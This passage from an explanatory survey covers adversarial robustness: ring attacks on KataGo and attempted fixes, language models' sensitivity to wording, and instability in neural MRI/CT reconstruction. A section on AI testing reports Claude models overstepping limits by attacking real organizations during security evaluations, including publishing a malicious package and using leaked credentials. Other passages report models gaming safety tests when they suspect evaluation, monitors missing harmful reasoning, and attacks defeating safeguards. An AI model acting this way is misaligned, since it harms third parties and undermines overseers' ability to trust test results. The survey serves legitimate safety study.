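Wu suspects that as the network passes information around the ring, it counts the same liberties several times and so rates the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for the ring shape itself causing the error. They changed a single stone to break a ring without altering who was winning or which move was best, and many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently. The largest differences were in a few parts of one late layer. This locates the error but doesn't show that the network counts the same liberties more than once.

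The adversary is a poor player in general. Over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked as a novice, and a member of the team who barely knew the game beat it. Strength isn't transitive here, since beginners beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

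People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo program on the same server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten four more leading programs this way. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another. The strategy worked better against new programs when people played it, probably because a person can adapt the general idea to each one.

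### Three attempts at repair

Wu had fixed known weaknesses by hand before. For example, Go programs often misjudge the ladder, a long zigzag chase that beginners learn early, so KataGo has a separate routine that works out ladders and gives the result to the network.

In December 2022 Wu tried a similarly direct repair for rings, a form of adversarial training. About 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from positions where the attack was under way, and that share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Five months later, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. But after further training against the repaired network, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

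Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries against later versions of KataGo. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. They also found a different "gift" attack, which won 91% at 512 visits but won less often when KataGo searched more. In it, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't capture one back, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, which cut their win rates to 3% and 0%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made larger rings and won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

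The second attempt alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of games to adversaries it had trained against. But one more round of attack produced an adversary that won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two others, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but no more than 5% at 4,096, so the training offered some protection. KataGo also became somewhat weaker at ordinary play, with the original network winning 66% of its games against the final one.

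The ring patterns in these attacks differed in size, position and what lay inside them. A person who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them, but KataGo's training didn't carry over in the same way. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of this work, plausibly suggests that ring positions are almost as varied as ordinary fights between groups but so rare in self-play that the network sees too few of them to learn from, and that what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough.

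The third attempt changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might misjudge a large ring because it can't easily process the whole shape. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of a top professional. But in one small test position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%.

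This table shows how well adversaries did against the repaired network each was trained to beat, when that network had 65,536 visits per move. The last column also counts the training of the earlier adversaries they started from.

| Repaired network | New adversary's win rate | Its training cost, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
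| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The rise from 27% to 56% came partly from a stronger attack, so it doesn't show that KataGo got worse. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the older network, where the earlier adversary had won 27%.

The transformer result shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution, but a much deeper transformer might do better. The attacker also used far more computation than the transformer it beat, mostly because the transformer had relatively little training. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.

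The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Wu began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, and the results don't show how those would do. Many more rounds of training might also work, since defending against a known attack takes little computation. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to train against them, so a faster way of finding attacks would help defenders. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while someone is attacking it, but tested neither.

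Programs can also prove results instead of estimating them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems that programs have solved completely, using a tree of moves that proves whether a group can survive. To keep the tree manageable, the programs ignore parts of the board that can't affect the answer. Such a proof holds however strange the position looks, but it settles only one local fight and doesn't show how to win a whole game.

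### Whether such positions matter

Rings of this kind are rare in normal games, so someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games has little reason to worry. Professionals and enthusiasts used the program for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

Although these positions are rare, an opponent can create them deliberately. The adversary reaches them from an empty board through legal moves, while KataGo chooses all its own replies. This makes the attack a more realistic threat than many attacks on image classifiers, which assume that someone can edit individual pixels. Self-play didn't prevent the problem because KataGo practised against an opponent with the same blind spot, which had no incentive to build rings and couldn't have exploited them.

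The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program shouldn't be called superhuman if strong human players can beat it. The dispute is partly about what "superhuman" means. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, "human-robust", which a program meets only if there is no point at which an ordinary skilled person could take over for a few moves and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because an amateur could save the ring almost every time, but it still beats every professional who plays a normal game against it. This is possible because very high average skill, even with a search through millions of positions, doesn't guarantee any minimum level of play against a worst-case opponent.

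## Language models when the wording or the setting changes

Unlike a Go program, which receives only legal positions, a language model has to handle anything a person can type. A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, computes a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. So do AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions on a computer, such as running a program or opening a web page.

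### Changes that should not matter

A pixel value can change by 3%, but a word can't. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewrite can leave it the same. A size limit like the one for pixels therefore makes little sense for text. Researchers instead choose kinds of change whose effect on the right answer they know in advance:

- rewording the question or changing its layout
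- reordering the sentences or the solved examples that come with it
- replacing names and numbers, and recomputing the answer
- adding a sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

If V(x) is the set of versions of question x, the counterpart of robust accuracy is

(number of questions x for which the model gets every version in V(x) right) / (number of questions).

Most studies report a model's average accuracy over all versions of a question, which can be much higher than the share of questions it gets right in every version. A model that gets each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten versions of a question right only about 60% of the time.

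### School maths with new numbers

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems. It has been public since 2021, so its answers may be in newer models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions. Each prompt included eight other problems with worked solutions before the test question.

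The researchers also made harder versions of the problems by adding conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and another version by adding one irrelevant statement. In one problem with an irrelevant statement, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

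| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | One irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data and not reasoning at all. The claim spread widely, and people still cite it as a finding about language models in general.

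The evidence from changed numbers is weak. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it striking that scores varied so much between the 50 test sets, but ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that chance alone would produce such variation. If a model gets each question right with probability p, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/100).

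If every answer were an independent draw, GPT-4o's scores (p = 0.95) would vary by 2.2 percentage points, and those of the chat version of Llama 3 8B (p = 0.74) by 4.4 points. The measured variation was smaller for both models, at 1.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.9 for Llama 3 8B.

The new questions also required harder arithmetic. In one template, a total that was 62 in the original question ranges from 100 to 500 in the new versions. The blog post estimates that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would get all three sums in that template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is about three-quarters as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but the estimate covers only one of the 100 templates.

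*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the models and confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger overall. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and four of those changes were no longer significant after allowing for the larger numbers. One of the eight, phi-2, stopped losing accuracy when it could write a short program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic.

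A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since a comparison based on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. In the original results, 22 of the 25 models had a lower average on the new versions. But all the models answered the same questions, so these aren't 25 independent pieces of evidence. If the new versions were slightly harder, nearly every model would do worse on them.

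Chance can't explain the drops in the last column of the table. Irrelevant sentences had already caused errors in earlier models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a 2023 example in which a model could work out Jessica's age until someone added a sentence about the age of another girl's father.

However, some of the added statements in GSM-Symbolic are ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donated items shouldn't count. Ambiguity doesn't explain other mistakes. When a question gave current prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

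### What newer models cope with

Changing the names and numbers in a math problem now reduces language models' accuracy only slightly. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. The model's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower than on the original versions, and it failed 1.8% of the problems after solving their originals. Letting it write and run programs did not make it more robust. By March 2026, leading models also lost almost no accuracy when clearly irrelevant sentences were added. They still often used the extra information when it might have been relevant, which is a sensible way to read a carelessly written question.

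*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used much harsher changes and much harder problems, from a mathematics competition for US high-school students. Some changes reversed the order of the words, for example, and others mixed in the text of a second problem. Each question came with an exact rule for undoing the change, and the mathematics stayed the same. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of their accuracy. Models with downloadable weights did far worse, with average losses of up to 54%, and some of them failed completely on some changes. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered questions, so its score doesn't show whether it could have solved them.

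Most of the 13 changes are far more disruptive than ordinary typing errors, though none imitates such errors. A model that can restore a sentence from reversed words should have little trouble with a few misspellings or a clumsy paraphrase.

Leading models also tolerate flaws in reasoning that someone else has started. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with steps missing or unnecessary steps added. GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 98% with missing steps and 99% with extra ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 99% with both. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, fell from 100% to 96% when the solution contained extra steps. When the given steps contained a mistake, some models found and corrected it, and others continued despite the contradiction.

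Language models show this tolerance across a wide range of tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems in areas including chemistry, biology and computer security, and finds that the systems match or surpass human experts in a growing number of fields. Language models have also written mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which a later section discusses.

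### Layout and order

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) defines prompt sensitivity as the effect of minor or seemingly irrelevant changes in the prompt (the text given to a model) on the model's output. A tester might write "Question:" in capitals, replace a colon with a dash, or reorder the solved examples. In one case from the survey of reasoning failures, renaming a function from "removeLowercase" to "remove_lowercase" made a model write incorrect code.

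Older models could be extremely sensitive to the wording and layout of a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 76 percentage points between two layouts with the same meaning, the largest that Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2024. Llama-2-70B-chat, a large model for its time, scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. These are extremes, and a typical change of layout matters much less. But a study with 20 models and 39 tasks found that paraphrasing the instructions could also change which model scored best.

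It is less clear how far larger models have solved the problem. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the instability persists in larger models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that it systematically shrinks as models in the same family get bigger. Training a model to follow instructions and including even one solved example in the prompt also reduce it. The two findings about size can both be true, since an effect that started at tens of points can shrink a great deal and still matter.

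Questions about images are an exception to the trend. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) changed only the format of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied less for the larger of two Qwen models (2.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the smaller one) but more for the larger of two Gemma models (5.9 points, compared with 3.9). Accuracy also varied substantially for models in the GPT-5.2 family.

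A lead of two or three points on a single prompt means little to someone choosing between two models. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) cites prompt sensitivity as one reason fixed benchmarks are not enough to judge language models in practice. Testing each model with several prompt layouts and reporting the range of scores would take more work but give a fairer comparison.

### When the text gets long

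Language models choose each token with the help of attention. The network gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it seems, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token has a score of s and n others have a score of 0, the weight of the first is

eˢ / (eˢ + n).

If an important token's attention score is 8 higher than every other token's, it gets 75% of the attention weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, but 9% when there are 30,000. Real networks have many sets of attention weights and can learn to score important tokens higher, so they may avoid this dilution.

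Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. They did not alter the text of the problems, so the models had nothing to decode. All the tested models with downloadable weights, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier ones grew. The leading commercial models lost less accuracy, but the researchers tested them with only one sequence length because of the cost.

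The researchers attribute the decline to the models' attention going to earlier, irrelevant work. Part of it may instead have come from the length limit, because answers cut off before they were finished counted as wrong. In either case, users of these models can avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for each unrelated task. Unlike the trouble with changed names and numbers, this weakness persisted in the larger models tested.

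### Text written to cause harm

An attacker who can write anything has far more freedom than one who can change each pixel by eight steps. The attacker may try to make a model give forbidden help, or may put text in a web page or e-mail to make an agent that reads it act against its user. Developers train models to refuse, and add separate programs that check the models' inputs and outputs.

Published safeguards have held up badly against adaptive attacks, much like the defences for image classifiers. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 safeguards. In the originally reported tests, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these safeguards, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Safeguards on commercial systems have improved, though testers at the AI Security Institute still found a way past those of every system they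 examined. The time they needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

In January 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that letting two early reasoning models think for longer made many kinds of attack less successful, often bringing the success rate close to zero. The extra time helped much less where the rules were ambiguous, because a model can't work out exactly what is allowed if the rules don't define it clearly.

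Even a low attack success rate can be too high if the attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 will get through about 63% of the time.

### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Some of the most serious test failures of 2026 happened without anyone attacking the models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and reported that a search of about 481 million records of model activity had found no others as severe.

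Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a secret. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models worked on their own for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Being able to work on a task for that long is a strength, but it also means that a model acting on a wrong assumption can do damage for many hours.

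In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public collection that programmers install most Python software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model's written reasoning included repeated claims that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Two experiments helped to change its view:

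- It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received, one at a time and without the history. They were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system.
- It restarted the model partway through the task with clearer evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

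The first experiment suggests that the evidence was clear enough and that the model's history biased its reading of that evidence. The second suggests that the stated belief in a simulation did not drive the actions. Neither experiment establishes what the model internally represented as true, and Anthropic describes its evidence from inside the network as weak.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model checked whether the internet it was using was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in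 most reruns it continued.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. None included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. This is a distribution shift in the setting rather than the wording, and the models' passing results in other situations did not predict their behaviour in this one.

Anthropic has since built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure how often they would do the same on a real network.

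A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same error as the model. One kind that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. But monitoring may be getting harder in general. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties monitoring depends on are weakening. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack and the released models have safeguards that testers had switched off.

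Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it wouldn't prevent every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the four from one at the AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest security tests, and resumed most of its testing after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring.

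### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently because it correctly suspects that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often state that they are being tested, guess at the purpose, and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models.

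A good test result can be nearly useless as evidence of a model's normal behaviour if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, but suspects a test in 95% of them and always behaves well in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 5%, so the model misbehaves in 20% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If suspicion makes no difference, the true rate is 1%. The test score is the same in both cases, so testers also need to measure how suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

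Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, although one would expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. A correct description of the test's purpose raised the model's score, and a wrong one lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

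A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, tested the added line on only one task, and calls the results very tentative.

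The two findings may be compatible, because the line in the second experiment revealed part of the test's purpose, not only that it was a test, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose was what mattered. A model can then look safer than it is if it guesses the purpose correctly, or less safe if it guesses wrongly.

A test score alone can't show whether it overstates or understates how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is a better check than asking models whether they noticed the test. The comparison works best for common decisions, such as whether an agent respects a warning. For rare and very harmful actions, developers can't wait for enough real cases to make it.

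## Neural networks that reconstruct MRI and CT scans

A computer works out MRI and CT images from the scanner's measurements. An MRI scanner measures the strengths of wave patterns that add up to the image, and a CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation the body absorbs along many lines. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan and can lower the radiation dose of a CT scan, and neural networks can produce clear images from surprisingly few. The networks' mistakes can be harder to catch than a classifier's wrong label on an X-ray, because the doctor has no correct image to check against.

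### Too few measurements to fix the image

Write the image as a list x of pixel values and the measurements as a list y. Then

y = Ax + e,

where the matrix A describes the physics of the scanner and e is noise. Finding x from y is called an inverse problem.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, so that A = [1 1]. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the measurement 1. Any method that returns a single image must return the same one in both cases, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The two images are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the larger error is at least half that, or about 0.71. The answer (0.5, 0.5) achieves this minimum, but its two equally grey pixels match neither image.

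The scanner can't register a change that raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. Mathematicians call the set of all such invisible changes the kernel of A. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels, reconstructed from a quarter of the usual measurements. There are 65,536 unknown values and 16,384 measurements, which leaves 49,152 independent directions in which the image can change without affecting the data.

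A reconstruction method therefore needs some information about what scans look like. Compressed sensing, the leading approach before neural networks, assumes that the image has a short description. For example, large areas of a scan have nearly constant brightness, so most differences between neighbouring pixels are close to zero. The program picks the image that fits the measurements and whose differences have the smallest total size.

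A network learns from examples instead. Developers take complete scans, compute the measurements that a faster scan would have produced, and train the network to reconstruct the complete images from them. According to Gottschling and colleagues, such networks are now more accurate than all traditional methods, although traditional methods tuned with machine learning can match them when the scan isn't shortened too much.

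### Why accuracy can cost stability

Real scanners also register some changes only faintly. Suppose that two images x and x′ differ by 1, that their measurements differ by only 0.01, and that a network Ψ recovers both images to within 0.1. Its two outputs must then be far apart:

‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖Ψ(Ax) − x‖ − ‖Ψ(Ax′) − x′‖ ≥ 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A change of 0.01 in the input thus changes the output by at least 0.8, so the network amplifies it at least 80 times. If the network recovered each image only to within 0.45, the same calculation would give a factor of 10. The more accurately a network recovers such a pair, the more unstable it must be, however it is designed or trained.

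If the noise is far below 0.01, this amplification is harmless and lets the network distinguish the two images. But noise that reaches 0.01 can turn the measurements of one image into those of the other, and the network will then show the wrong image with no sign of uncertainty.

Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for every continuous reconstruction method, including compressed sensing. They add that compressed sensing usually avoids it when A satisfies certain conditions, because two images with short descriptions then have nearly the same measurements only if the images themselves are nearly the same. This protection depends on the patient's scan having a short description.

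### Three tests of six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks in three ways:

- They searched for a tiny perturbation r of the image that changes the network's output as much as possible, that is, one for which ‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ is large and ‖r‖ is small. The idea is the same as in attacks on image classifiers.
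- They added small but clearly visible details to the image, such as card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether these were still visible in the reconstruction.
- They gave the network more measurements than it had in training, which should improve the image.

The table shows the results. A dash marks a combination that the main article doesn't report.

| Network | Type of scan | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
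|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% of measurements | Severe errors | Preserved | Not possible with this design |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% | Severe errors | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15% | Severe errors | Partly degraded | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 views | Moderately unstable | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views | – | Disappeared | Much worse image |
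| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% | – | Blurred | Worse image |

The two networks that preserved added details best were among the most sensitive to tiny perturbations, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. Some failures have simple explanations. For example, Ell 50 was trained only on pictures of ellipses, so its training included no letters or card symbols. Med 50 has the same design but was trained on medical images.

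The third test matters because some MRI scanners let the operator change the share of measurements taken for each scan. A hospital might need a separate network for each setting, and Antun and colleagues point out that each network would need its own safety tests.

The subtlest errors were the most worrying. The largest perturbation of a heart scan made Deep MRI's output almost unrecognisable, which any doctor would notice. The smallest perturbation was invisible in the image but produced false structures that could pass for anatomy. With AUTOMAP, a faint heart symbol in a brain scan faded away as the perturbation grew, and the damage looked like ordinary scanner noise.

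It is less clear how often this would happen without an attacker. Antun and colleagues took the harmful perturbation for Deep MRI and added random noise a quarter as large, and the false structures remained. They correctly infer that harmful perturbations have a nonzero probability, but in thousands of dimensions that probability can still be far too small to matter. They say it is hard to estimate, partly because patient movement and faulty equipment cause changes that don't behave like random noise. Gottschling and colleagues later gave an example in which random noise alone made Deep MRI remove a feature from the image. This is more direct evidence, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often it happens.

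The team also ran compressed sensing on the same perturbed measurements, and it was unaffected. The measurements therefore still contained enough information for a good image, and the networks caused the errors. But the team had designed the perturbations to fool the networks, so a fair comparison of stability needs a separate attack designed for compressed sensing, just as a fair test of a classifier's defence needs an attack adapted to that defence.

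### How a stable network invents detail

Gottschling and colleagues prove that even a perfectly stable network can hallucinate. In image reconstruction, a hallucination is a realistic-looking detail that is absent from the patient, and many researchers also use the word for a real detail that the network removes.

Suppose the training set contains a brain image with a detail of size 1, which the scanner registers with a strength of only 0.01. The network recovers this image to within 0.01, and its output never changes by more than twice the change in the measurements. Someone then scans the same brain without the detail, with noise of at most 0.01. The new measurements differ from the old ones by at most 0.02, so the network's output changes by at most 0.04. The output is therefore within 0.05 of the image with the detail, even though the detail is no longer there.

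They demonstrated this by training a network to recover a brain image containing two artificial details, a Mickey Mouse shape constructed to be invisible to the scanner and a thumb that the scanner registered clearly. Given measurements of the brain without either detail, the network drew Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The same thing happened in a simulated CT scan with the word "SIAM", which showed up only faintly in the measurements.

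For any pair of images that the scanner can barely tell apart, a method that returns one image will either recover both but be unstable, meaning that small changes in the measurements can greatly change its output, recover one and invent or miss a detail in the other, or return a blur between the two. Training on more scans of the same kind doesn't remove this limit, because the measurements don't contain the missing information.

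The theorem is less informative about how often this problem occurs with real scans. Another theorem states that if a network has small errors on a finite collection of images, even the training and test sets combined, it will hallucinate with high probability on infinitely many larger collections that contain those images. These larger collections exist mathematically, but the theorem does not show that images of real patients' brains form one.

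However, invented detail occurs in practice. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition to reconstruct images from shortened MRI scans, even some of the highest-ranked entries produced it. The organisers called such features "not acceptable", especially when they mimic normal structures that are missing or abnormal in the patient.

### Good networks that no program can find

In 2022, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that a stable and accurate network can exist even though no training algorithm can find it. This barrier is unrelated to missing measurements.

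A small example shows how a correct network can exist but be impossible to compute. Suppose the two-pixel scanner measures a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, and we want the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|, as in compressed sensing. If a₁ is slightly larger than a₂, the only answer is (1/a₁, 0). If it is slightly smaller, the only answer is (0, 1/a₂). A program that reads both numbers digit by digit may find 1.000… each time. It has to answer after finitely many digits, but there are other numbers that start with the same digits and have a completely different answer. So although a network that gives the right answer exists for each pair of numbers, no program can find it in every case.

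The theorem applies this reasoning to training. For any whole number K above 2, there are well-behaved problems for which good networks exist, but no algorithm can compute one that is correct to K digits with probability above one half. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, though it may need unlimited training data, and it can reach K − 2 digits with limited data. For example, if K is 3, training could reliably give one correct digit with limited data and two with unlimited data, but not three.

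Like most impossibility results, this one shows that hard cases exist without establishing that a particular MRI scanner poses one. Colbrook and colleagues also gave conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable and accurate networks, and they built a type of network that is provably stable. Their work doesn't rule out using networks, but it is a reason to check which kind of problem a scanner poses.

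### Whether classical methods are safer

Martin Genzel, Jan Macdonald and Maximilian März made the comparison missing from the six-network study by searching for the most damaging changes to the measurements for several standard networks and, separately, for total-variation minimization, a form of compressed sensing that favours images with few changes in brightness. They tested both approaches on artificial signals, simulated MRI and CT measurements, and real data from the fastMRI collection. In contrast to the earlier findings, networks without any special defence withstood both random noise and deliberate attacks about as well as total-variation minimization.

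Some researchers recommend adding random noise to the measurements during training. Training on noiseless data doesn't teach a network to ignore tiny changes, so it can learn to use them as information. Gottschling and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with three copies of a network, trained on noiseless, slightly noisy and very noisy measurements. The more noise a copy was trained on, the more stable and less accurate it was. Developers can therefore adjust the noise to balance accuracy and stability, and a moderate amount can add a lot of stability with only a small loss of accuracy. Noise doesn't fully solve the problem, since AUTOMAP was also trained with it and still failed the test with tiny perturbations.

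In 2021, Mohammad Zalbagi Darestani, Akshay Chaudhari and Reinhard Heckel compared trained networks with compressed sensing and with networks that need no training data. All the methods were vulnerable when attacked separately. The methods also lost similar amounts of accuracy when the researchers tuned them on one kind of scan and used them on another. Those that produced better images overall also recovered small details better. The researchers concluded that the best trained networks improve on traditional methods without being less robust.

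This evidence undermines the claim that instability is unique to neural networks, but it doesn't fully settle how robust compressed sensing can be. Gottschling and colleagues cite other studies in which compressed sensing withstood worst-case noise, and suggest that its robustness depends on how a team implements it. They add that some of the instability in the 2021 comparison may come from the measurements themselves, since greatly shortened scans make the problem moderately unstable for any method.

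The good results are compatible with the trade-off, which applies only when two realistic images have nearly the same measurements. A network can be both accurate and stable if real scans never include such pairs. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often patients' anatomy differs in ways that matter to a doctor but hardly affect the measurements.

### Measuring how much invention is unavoidable

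Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turn this question into something that a program can estimate. For a given measurement y, they consider all the realistic images that agree with it to within the noise. They call this the feasible set. Its diameter D is the greatest distance between any two images in it, and it limits every method in two ways:

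- For at least one image in the set, the error is D/2 or more.
- If the method returns a realistic image that fits the measurements, the error is never more than D.

In the two-pixel example, suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only realistic images. Then D is 1.41. The blurred answer has an error of 0.71 whichever image is correct. A method that always produces a realistic image gives sharper-looking output, but its error will sometimes be 1.41, twice as large.

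Any method that fits the measurements and returns one image, or several very similar ones, will therefore invent details of a size up to D/2 for some possible patient, even if the method is very stable. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that adding noise during training doesn't protect against hallucinations, even though it helps against attacks. The remedies are to take more or better measurements, or to show the doctor several different images that fit the data.

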